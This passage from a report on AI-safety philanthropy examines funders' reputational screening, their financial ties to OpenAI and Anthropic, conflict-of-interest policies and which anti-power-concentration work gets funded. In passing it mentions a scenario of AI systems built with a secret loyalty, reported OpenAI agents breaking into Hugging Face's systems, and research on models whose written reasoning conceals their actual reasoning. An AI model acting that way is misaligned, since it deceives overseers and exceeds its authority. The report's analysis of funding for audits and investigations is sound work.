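| Good Ventures left areas worth under 5% of its giving | Its own announcement |
| It declined some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Muehlhauser's confirmation |
| It ended support for the Foundation for American Innovation | Its grant record |
| It ended support for many Republican-leaning think tanks | Todd's report, which names one |
| Staff could rarely argue for exceptions | Habryka's account, from private conversations |
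| Reputation was the main reason | Inference; Moskovitz gave several reasons |

### Why conservative grantees matter

Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill limiting a president's use of AI would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Many Republicans would have to support it. Even under a Democratic president, most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

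Republican legislators are more likely to listen to organisations they already know. A conservative think tank can argue for audits of police AI as a limit on government power, and can tell a legislator's staff which wording their voters would accept. A progressive group could make the same argument, but its audience might suspect it of trying to weaken a Republican administration. That suspicion is especially damaging to work on power concentration, because a rule that only one party supports looks like an attack on the other, and the next government may repeal it.

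However, Good Ventures may be the wrong funder for such a think tank even if it is willing to pay. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, described Horizon's fellows as part of an effort to shift policy towards the existential risks of AI, and pointed out that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. A conservative group that took their money would be open to the same criticism. Muehlhauser similarly wrote that some organisations achieve more with money from other donors. The most important question is whether conservative groups can get enough money from any source.

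### How reputational screening works

#### Delegation to advisers

Moskovitz and Tuna cannot read every application, so Coefficient's staff have to predict what the two donors will accept. Suppose a programme officer has ten good policy projects, each with a 10% chance of seriously embarrassing the donors. If the donors studied all ten, they might reject one and approve nine. If they don't have time, the officer has to guess which to recommend. Recommending the wrong one could make the donors less willing to accept the officer's other recommendations, but nobody will complain about a good project they never heard of, so the officer may drop all ten.

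Delegation can also make donors bolder. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz manage uncertainty by investing in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgement. She said she came to see AI safety as urgent partly because she trusted her colleagues. Trusted advisers can recommend work that would make the donor uneasy. This becomes difficult when an adviser is free to judge a project's merits but not its effect on the donor's reputation.

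#### Refusal by association

Critics can blame a donor for something a grantee does years later. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco district attorney whom voters recalled in 2022. Moskovitz wrote that the grant was for unrelated work and that he had not voted for Boudin. He and Tuna published a clarification, but it barely changed their reputation in the city.

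A donor concerned about reputation has reason to look beyond the project itself. Suppose the donor funds a former government lawyer's work on an audit bill, and a conservative group that also campaigns against immigration supports the bill. A journalist could then link the donor to the anti-immigration campaign through the lawyer and the group. The donor cannot investigate every ally of every grantee, so it is quicker to avoid the whole network. Groups then lose funding because of who else attends their events or supports their bills, even if their own work is uncontroversial.

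#### Self-censorship by applicants

A lawyer who has heard that a funder avoids partisan work might still apply but leave a conservative co-sponsor out of the proposal or remove a chapter on abuses by the current president. The funder then receives few bold proposals, so it can honestly say that it rarely rejects one.

Based on Habryka's reports, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He wrote that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. Habryka also suspected that an organisation could lose its grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures. This was a guess, but applicants who believe it have a reason to keep quiet even if it is false. Muehlhauser warned against such guesses, writing that most of the explanations he had heard for Coefficient's rejections were wrong. He wrote that Coefficient often declined projects it considered good because it was not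 the right funder or had other priorities that quarter.

#### Dependence on one large donor

A refusal does much more damage if the applicant has no other source of funding. Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often 80% of the budget of the groups it supported. Groups in the excluded categories could apply for only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups.

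Good Ventures' 5% figure makes the exits look smaller than they were for the groups affected. Habryka put its annual giving through Coefficient at about $600 million, and 5% of that is $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million to all causes in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). A funder of that size could have replaced the lost grants only by dropping most of what it already supported.

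Dependence also strengthens the other three mechanisms. An adviser with one main client has more reason to keep that client's trust, and an applicant with one likely funder has more reason to avoid offending that funder.

### The case for caution

Moskovitz and Tuna are giving away their own money, and nobody else has a right to it. A donor who believes that a grant would do harm should not have to make it because an adviser disagrees. Most of Good Ventures' critics accepted this. They objected that so many groups had come to depend on one couple's preferences, and Moskovitz shared this concern. He wrote that he wanted other donors to support the areas he had left and regretted not having done more to bring them in.

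Caution might also protect other grantees. A scandal over one policy group could make a legislator unwilling to meet any other group that Coefficient funds. But it is unclear how much protection the exits provided. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that most of the previous year's hostile coverage was about work that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. Senior officials still attacked Moskovitz's network in 2026. The attacks might have been worse without the exits, but there is no way to check. Moskovitz had not expected criticism to stop, and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

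Donors who want to keep access to both parties have a good reason to avoid partisan groups. Horizon could not place fellows in Republican offices if its funders treated it as an arm of the Democratic Party. This justifies refusing partisan work on both sides or funding both sides equally, but not a stricter limit on the right than on the left. Good Ventures has never published what limit, if any, it applies to left-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so outsiders cannot tell whether its policy was neutral.

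### Remedies in use

#### More donors

Coefficient Giving has reduced its dependence on Good Ventures. In 2024 Habryka was willing to bet that Good Ventures accounted for more than 90% of the giving that Coefficient influenced, though he thought the share might be much lower for AI policy. In 2025 other donors provided about a fifth of the total. In September 2026 Coefficient announced that Joe Huston would manage its multi-donor funds and expand its advice to major philanthropists.

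Habryka doubted that new donors would help if they gave through Coefficient, because its staff would still consider how each grant affected Moskovitz. He thought a large new donor should hire some of those staff and start a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that his power over Coefficient came from the lack of other donors, so adding some would make it more independent. He also offered to leave its board. Habryka's plan would separate the donors' reputations more clearly, but a new organisation would take time to build and have to repeat some of the research.

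Todd recommended that smaller donors focus on the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did some of this in 2024, when it allocated more than $19 million instead of the planned $5 million to $15 million. Even so, Todd thought large gaps remained.

#### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives money to other people, who choose the final recipients. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists six evaluators and an expected budget of $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's current round. If five evaluators consider a conservative group too risky, the sixth can still recommend it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes another new option, a fund that makes early, fast grants and accepts that some will fail. It covers AI governance, including how to govern the world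 after AI surpasses human abilities.

Regranting changes who judges a project but does not hide where the money came from. Moskovitz once proposed giving a large sum to an independent regranter so he could truthfully say he had not chosen the grants. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this, and after the Boudin affair he agreed.

The people who run a regranting fund can also be cautious. Habryka, who helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, said in 2026 that the fund had stopped giving advances to advocacy organisations. He estimated that this had delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding and affected about 25 groups. An advocacy group that needs money before a vote may not get it in time if it has to wait for the main round.

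#### Published exclusions

A funder can also tell people what it won't fund. Muehlhauser's first post in the 2024 exchange did not mention Good Ventures' limit on right-of-centre work, and he disclosed it after a reader asked whether the omission meant anything. The reader did not object to the limit but argued that a funder of this size should be open about it. Someone who cares about conservative AI policy might decide to earn money to donate to that work if they knew the largest funder would not fund it.

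Moskovitz wrote that he preferred to explain less because any additional information gave critics more to attack. Private funds can offer more discretion. Longview sends the reports on its private funds directly to donors and does not publish them, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. This can protect a grantee from unwanted attention, but it makes it harder for other donors to see which projects still need money.

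A funder can state its limits without discussing individual applicants. It could say, for example, that it does not support groups that endorse candidates but will consider conservative and progressive think tanks on the same terms. Coefficient could also publish how many grants its staff recommended in each broad category and how many Good Ventures declined. A conservative group would then know whether applying was worth its time, and other donors could see where Good Ventures had left a gap.

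## Funders' ties to AI companies

Much of the money that could pay for work against AI-enabled power concentration depends on the value of AI companies. Some donors founded these companies or work for them, others invested early, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. These ties matter more here than in most charitable causes because company leaders are among the people who might seize power. In Davidson and co-authors' company scenario, a chief executive orders AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model. A donor who wants to prevent that may have to fund auditors, lawyers or whistleblowers to restrain the head of the company that made the donor rich.

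### Who owns what

The OpenAI Foundation is both a charity and OpenAI's parent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company when OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. It also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace any director at any time, so it could dismiss leaders who tried to misuse the company's models. But after the restructuring, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Even then, most of the foundation's directors would be supervising a company they also help run.

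Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared the OpenAI Foundation's close connection to the company with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Those deals created foundations governed separately from the companies. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the connection on the grounds that the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. That also gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid work that would hold the company back.

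Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, but giving those shares away would still leave them with most of their votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, describes a special share held by a company that the seven founders own. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits, so the founders could give away 80% of their equity and keep all of those votes. The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the company's board.

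Two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Pollard reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, its grant budget depends on Anthropic's success.

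In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its published grant record that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy.

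The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Dario is chief executive. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and Open Philanthropy in 2024, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

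### How much new money there is

The best-known estimate of the new wealth is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. It puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that a year would add $37 billion to annual giving. The added giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

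Much of the money depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and so far only Anthropic has. It sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had not listed when Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, described Anthropic as the first dedicated frontier AI lab to go public.

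*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives enough detail to update the Anthropic part of the estimate. It covers a fund that the company announced in October, after Ransohoff's essay.

| Source of money | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 | Value at Anthropic's listing price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's founders | Part of the remaining $150 billion | $112 billion |
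| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | Part of the remaining $150 billion | About $66 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Not included | About $70 billion |

At the listing price, the three Anthropic sources come to about $248 billion, far more than Ransohoff expected from the company. But charities cannot spend this money yet. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying the money out.

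The total also changes every day. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $87.64 on their third. That fall reduced the value of the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares by about $8 billion, roughly as much as Coefficient has directed since 2014. TNW argued that the budget for checking AI companies will shrink in a crash, just when checking them becomes more important. The budget would clearly shrink, but it is less certain that checking would become more important, because a crash could also leave the companies with less money and political influence.

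### When a foundation must sell its shares

Under section 4943 of the US tax code, a private foundation and its "disqualified persons", including its main donors, their close relatives and its managers, may together hold at most 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. Anything above the limit is an "excess business holding".

If a couple who own 30% of an AI start-up give a third of their shares to their foundation, they keep 20%. That uses up the whole allowance, so the foundation's 10% is all excess. The foundation has five years to sell, and the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large or complicated gift. If the shares are worth $1 billion and the foundation keeps them past the deadline, it owes $100 million in tax. If it still doesn't sell, it can owe another $2 billion.

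Congress wrote the rule in 1969 to stop families from using foundations to control businesses, not to stop a foundation from depending on one company, and it will probably do little about the new AI wealth. A foundation is exempt if it and any related foundations hold no more than 2% of the company's voting stock and 2% of the value of all its shares. If the stakes of Anthropic's founders are equal, each has pledged $16 billion, or about 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Each founder could therefore put the full pledge into a separate foundation that never sold a share. If the seven used one foundation, it would hold more than 7%, and their special voting share could become a problem.

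The rule also covers donor-advised funds, but very few Anthropic employees could give enough to exceed 2%. It does not apply to the Public Benefit Fund, which is an ordinary company, or to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, its 26% stake would exceed the limit, and it would have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion, about 200 times what it granted in 2025.

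### How a tie could bias a grant

The simplest danger is that a donor with shares in an AI company loses money if its grant succeeds. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of the company's shares and is considering a $2 million grant to a group campaigning for independent audits. Its staff think the grant would make an audit law 1 percentage point more likely, and that the law would reduce the company's value by 2%. The expected loss on the shares is 1% × 2% × $10 billion = $2 million, as much as the grant. A foundation that had sold its shares would avoid this loss.

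Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove this incentive. If a founder intends to spend the money on malaria, a fall in the share price would hurt people with malaria, so protecting the price can feel like a duty. Someone who owns Anthropic shares might also gain from a scandal at OpenAI, or from a rule that costs Anthropic's rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Such a donor could therefore fund too much scrutiny of one company and too little of another.

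Loyalty could matter even to donors who have sold all their company shares. Engineers who have worked with a chief executive for years may find it hard to imagine that person staging a coup, and may see a grant to study the possibility as an insult. There is some evidence against this. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile Pirate Wires article about the new donors. The signatories were willing to criticise what their employers were doing, but they did not have to accuse anyone of wanting power, and signing a statement is much easier than paying for a lawsuit against one's own managers.

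A charity that hopes to receive money from Anthropic's employees in spring 2027 also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes this winter. This incentive could be strongest for small groups that have never had a grant from these donors, since they have the most to gain.

Shared beliefs are the hardest tie to deal with. Many people at Anthropic, and many who advise AI safety donors, think it is better to have a safety-minded company at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Someone who believes this will prefer projects that help the company act responsibly over projects that would take power away from it. The belief may be right, but a group that trusted its own intentions could use the same argument to justify keeping the strongest models for itself, which is a risk factor for a coup. A donor who sells their shares still holds the belief, and an adviser who agrees with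 the donor will not notice anything wrong.

### Evidence from other fields

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi found that large companies' charitable foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times companies' annual PAC contributions and equal to 35% of their federal lobbying spending. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI philanthropy.

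This finding applies most directly to money that an AI company controls, such as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's promise to keep the fund's shares out of politics may not prevent such grants, because the grants in the study were ordinary charitable gifts. The finding applies much less to individual employees, because they choose their own charities and no executive can easily direct thousands of separate donations towards one legislator's district.

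*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, examined public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's in wording more than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

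The economists could not tell how much of this came from grantees changing their views and how much from companies choosing groups that were about to say something useful. Either way, a regulator may mistake two connected comments for independent support. AI policy groups regularly write such comments, so researchers could repeat the test by comparing Anthropic's comments with those of groups that its founders and employees fund, before and after the money arrives in 2027. If individual donors behave like corporate foundations, the groups' comments and Anthropic's should become more alike.

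In the best-known case of a think tank losing staff who criticised a funder, the money came from a wealthy individual as well as a company. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Barry Lynn, who ran a team studying monopolies at the New America think tank in Washington, posted a statement praising the decision. According to the New York Times, New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from Schmidt's family foundation.

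The Times reported that Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with the statement. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that the team would have to leave, and wrote in an email that Lynn was "imperiling the institution as a whole". Slaughter denied acting for Google and said the reason was that Lynn had not been open or collegial. Google denied threatening to withdraw its money.

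This is only one case, and the people involved disagree about the cause. But it is the closest parallel to individual AI donors, because much of the tie ran through Schmidt, who had made a fortune at Google and chaired New America's board. If the Times was right, he needed only to express displeasure. Lynn's team then set up the Open Markets Institute and continued to criticise Google with money from other donors. A similar AI team could do the same only if it found other donors quickly, which is much harder in a field that depends so heavily on Good Ventures.

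### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also put pressure on critics it has never funded. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of OpenAI's court case with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop its restructuring. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI asked for internal communications about the groups' organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk.

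OpenAI had some grounds for asking. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was reasonable to ask who was funding groups that had taken a rival's side in court.

But some of the requests covered much more than Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time to serve a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode was helping to pass. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Both denied that Musk had funded them. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company's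 conduct "doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas do not seem to have uncovered a campaign run by Musk. Calvin said that Encode had objected and handed over nothing, and that OpenAI had not pursued the matter. California passed SB 53 in September. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions.

Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also received a subpoena. A $50,000 legal bill would have used up a third of what Tallinn's fund recommended for the group in 2025. The risk that a company could demand a charity's messages may frighten a whistleblower more than the cost does.

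Funders can reduce this pressure fairly cheaply. Several could pay into a legal defence fund open to any grantee, and help small groups get insurance before they publish anything controversial. They could also pay for secure record-keeping and for advice on which conversations are legally privileged. A charity must never destroy records after it receives a subpoena, but it can decide in advance not to collect unnecessary information about sources.

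### Critics with money from the companies' owners

Some groups have criticised AI companies while taking money from funders with ties to them. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that opposed the company's attempt to weaken nonprofit control. The OpenAI Foundation gave PICO $450,000 in general support in a round announced in December 2025. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition and keep urging the foundation to give more. That criticism is fairly easy for a foundation to accept, so a grant to a group that was suing to remove OpenAI's directors would be stronger evidence that the foundation tolerates criticism.

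Tallinn's record is more convincing, because he has funded work that could hurt Anthropic despite owning shares in it. His fund has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence. It also funds the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, the news site that got Anthropic to reveal the restriction on its gift to Public First Action. Tallinn also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic.

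According to TNW, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the company after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, joined him. Coefficient funds Redwood, so OpenAI could not threaten Redwood's budget, but it did control Redwood's access to the building and the evidence. Coefficient's personal ties are closer to Anthropic than to OpenAI, so an equally critical investigation of Anthropic would be a better test of Redwood's independence.

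These examples show that a tie does not always silence critics, but not how often it does.

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Democracy is one of its priorities. None of the ten gets its wealth mainly from OpenAI or Anthropic, although their investments probably include shares in large technology companies. That averages $100 million a year, a twentieth of what Coefficient expected to give to all causes in 2026. If the foundations choose to use the money this way, it is more than enough to support every critic of AI companies that Coefficient might be reluctant to fund.

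### What conflict-of-interest policies can and cannot fix

Tax law forbids most financial dealings between a private foundation and its main donors, but it does not stop a foundation from refusing to fund a critic. Funders therefore have to write their own policies.

Most policies start with disclosure. In its record of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, Open Philanthropy disclosed an engagement and a shared house that readers could not have discovered from tax returns. Outsiders could then discount its judgement of OpenAI, but disclosure may not make the judgement better. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to advise other people on the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who were paid when the other person guessed accurately suggested $16.48 on average. Those who were paid when the guess was too high suggested $20.16, or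 $24.16 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Some seem to have felt that exaggerating was fair once the other person had been warned.

Grantmakers have reputations to protect and work with the same people for years, so they may behave better than strangers in an experiment. The result is still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Under a recusal policy, a programme officer whose husband works at Anthropic would leave decisions on grants that affect the company to a colleague. This works well when only one or two people have a tie, but badly when the main donor has one, when the colleague hopes to work at Anthropic next year, or when everyone on the team learned about AI safety from the same people. Recusal also covers only grants that somebody has proposed, so it doesn't help when nobody suggests a lawsuit because everyone assumes the donor would dislike it.

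Selling the shares removes the financial incentive and leaves donors with almost the same amount to give away. A foundation that sells $1 billion of Anthropic shares and buys a broad mix of investments would owe only a small tax on its investment income, and it would no longer lose much if an audit law passed. It would miss any further rise in Anthropic's share price, which some donors expect to be very large. Founders who want to keep their influence over Anthropic could still sell, because they hold most of their votes through the special share and would keep those.

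A donor who sells their shares in an AI company may still be loyal to it and share beliefs with the people there. To keep those ties from influencing grants, the donor has to let someone who thinks differently make the decisions. For example, an Anthropic founder could put $100 million into an independent fund for work on power inside AI companies, choose trustees who have never worked in the industry, and give up any right to replace them or take the money back. The trustees could then make five-year grants so that a critic of Anthropic would not need to seek renewal every year. A donor-advised fund would not make the decisions independent, because the founder would still recommend each grant.

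## What gets funded and what does not

Donors can legally pay for almost every kind of work against AI-enabled power concentration, but each kind of donor finds some of it difficult to fund. In the table below, "open" means the donor can pay for the work in the ordinary way. "Limited" means the donor can pay for only part of it, must meet extra conditions or takes a substantial risk. "Closed" means the law forbids the donor from paying for it. An AI-company donor is a founder or employee who still holds the company's shares and gives in their own name.

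| Work | Foundation | Donor-advised fund | Individual | AI-company donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on hidden loyalties in models | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Checks inside companies | Open | Open | Open | Limited: ties to the company |
| Policy research | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Lobbying to limit government AI use | Limited: tax on earmarked grants | Limited: sponsor's policy | Open, but usually no deduction | Limited: fear of retaliation against the company |
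| Litigation | Limited: political exposure | Limited: sponsor may freeze grants | Open | Limited: ties to the company |
| Journalism | Open | Open | Open | Limited: ties to the company |
| Whistleblower support | Open | Limited: no payments to individuals | Open | Limited: ties to the company |
| Candidates | Closed: tax law | Closed: tax law | Limited: cap on gifts to a candidate | Limited: public donation records |
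| Activists abroad | Limited: host country's law | Limited: sponsor's policy | Limited: host country's law | Limited: host country's law |

Of the 36 combinations, 18 are open, 16 are limited and two are closed. The law sets the limit in six of the limited ones. In the other ten, the limit comes from a sponsor's policy, a donor's fear of exposure or a tie to a company, so somebody could choose to lift it. These ratings are judgements, and a foundation that sues governments every year would probably rate litigation as open.

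If these constraints determined where the money went, research would be well funded, while lobbying and litigation would depend on individuals with no stake in an AI company. Published grants offer a partial test of this prediction.

### The Future of Life Institute's 13 projects

Very few grant programmes have power concentration as their stated subject. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes one that offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. The last round of applications closed in October 2024. If the institute spent the full amount, the average project received about $308,000. Nine of the projects are:

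| Kind of work | Projects |
|---|---|
| Journalism | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* articles on AI developers' influence over politics, information and the military; CalMatters and The Markup's investigations and data on AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions |
| Research on threats | An index of how far AI concentrates power under different types of government; Formation Research's model of how power could become permanently "locked in"; a review of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance |
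| Policy research | A framework for when federal agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases against AI companies |
| Technical work | A Center for AI Safety call for research on safeguards that users cannot strip out of open models; simulations at Mila, a research institute, of defences against AI manipulation of public debate; OpenMined's system for paying data owners without taking their data |

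Several of these concern concentration of power in a broader sense than a small group escaping every check. OpenMined's system, for example, would mainly help publishers and other data owners bargain with AI companies. The surveillance review and the index relate more closely to the danger that a government will no longer need its citizens' cooperation.

None of the nine projects is a lobbying campaign, a lawsuit, a whistleblower service or an election campaign. This is partly because the programme required applicants to work at a nonprofit or university, or find a fiscal sponsor. The institute also warned that some payments might come from one of its donor-advised funds, whose sponsor would run its own checks and make the final decision.

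But some rules had nothing to do with charity law or reputation. The institute said it would probably not be persuaded by projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms". A lawsuit that enforces an existing privacy law against a police force could fail this test, even though the institute invited proposals on legal remedies. Review by outside experts may also have favoured applicants who were used to writing research plans. The institute offered multi-year projects only one-year award letters, which would make it risky to start a case that might last four years.

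The Future of Life Institute has also funded work outside the programme. Its *2025 Grants* includes support for "Unmasking AI", which studies the relationship between large technology companies and governments and aims to change policy. The institute has its own 501(c)(4) and has funded Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws.

### Help for people without a project

Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, by contrast, did not require applicants to have a project or even expertise in the subject. Forethought, which published the report on AI-enabled coups, offered seed funding, consulting contracts, advice from its researchers and introductions to funders and fiscal sponsors. It wanted people with backgrounds in fields such as national security, computer security, AI auditing and antitrust, and listed advocacy as something they might do. Applications closed on 1 February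 2026.

This could help someone like the former government lawyer, who might otherwise give up before writing a proposal. It cannot remove later constraints. If Forethought helped the lawyer start a group to lobby for audits, the group would still need donors willing to fund lobbying. Forethought named no budget for the scheme, so the scheme is better evidence of a perceived shortage of projects than of how much money was available to fix it.

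### Recounting Coefficient's grants

A 2026 forum post for donors counted 158 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, only three of them for policy work. The author had searched the database for the word "policy", which misses grants to policy organisations if the grant's title doesn't contain the word. Commenters soon pointed out several missing grants, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Center for a New American Security and an AI governance group at Oxford.

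Two parts of the grant records allow a better count: a list of 25 AI grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) from around early 2025, and the June 2025 awards in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, 16 of which concern AI. Here, a grant counts as policy work if it supports research on laws and institutions, training for policy careers, or advocacy.

| | Around early 2025 | June 2025 | Together |
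|---|---|---|---|
| AI grants | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Policy grants | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Value of all AI grants | $27.9 million | $56.0 million | $83.9 million |
| Value of policy grants | $14.1 million | $11.1 million | $25.2 million |
| Policy share by value | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The totals leave out one technical grant with no published amount. Policy's share varies widely because a few large grants dominate. In June, a $25.6 million grant went to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. BlueDot also teaches AI governance, so counting part of that grant as policy work would raise June's share. These 41 grants are not a random sample of the year, but they show that policy was a substantial part of Coefficient's AI giving. Even the original three grants were sizable. One was worth $11.5 million over two years and went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according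 to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

The forum post was mainly a search for grants to 501(c)(4)s, and the recount changes little on that point. Only two of the 41 grants were explicitly for advocacy. Global Shield received $2.32 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy recommended $580,236 for Good Ancestors to promote policies in Australia. Together they make up 3.5% of the total value. None of the 41 grant titles mentions power concentration, litigation or whistleblowers, although groups that receive general support can still work on those subjects.

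The technical grants may contain more work relevant to power concentration than the policy grants. Good Ventures gave OpenMined $10.9 million for secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could let outsiders test a model without the company handing it over. The University of Illinois received $615,000 to develop zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits, which would let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Two other grants funded studies of encoded reasoning, where a model's written reasoning conceals its actual reasoning. All of this work could help an auditor find a secret loyalty, but a search for grants on power concentration would miss it.

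Coefficient also invited a wider range of proposals than these grants suggest. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed six subjects for its AI governance call:

- technical AI governance
- policy development
- the policies of frontier AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient expected its governance giving to keep growing but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves, according to a copy of the call on Granted AI. If staff propose more of the projects, their ideas about what is useful will matter more.

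Public records also leave out a lot of money. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and does not publish most of its grants. Politically exposed work is probably more common among unpublished grants, since its donors and grantees have the strongest reason to ask for privacy.

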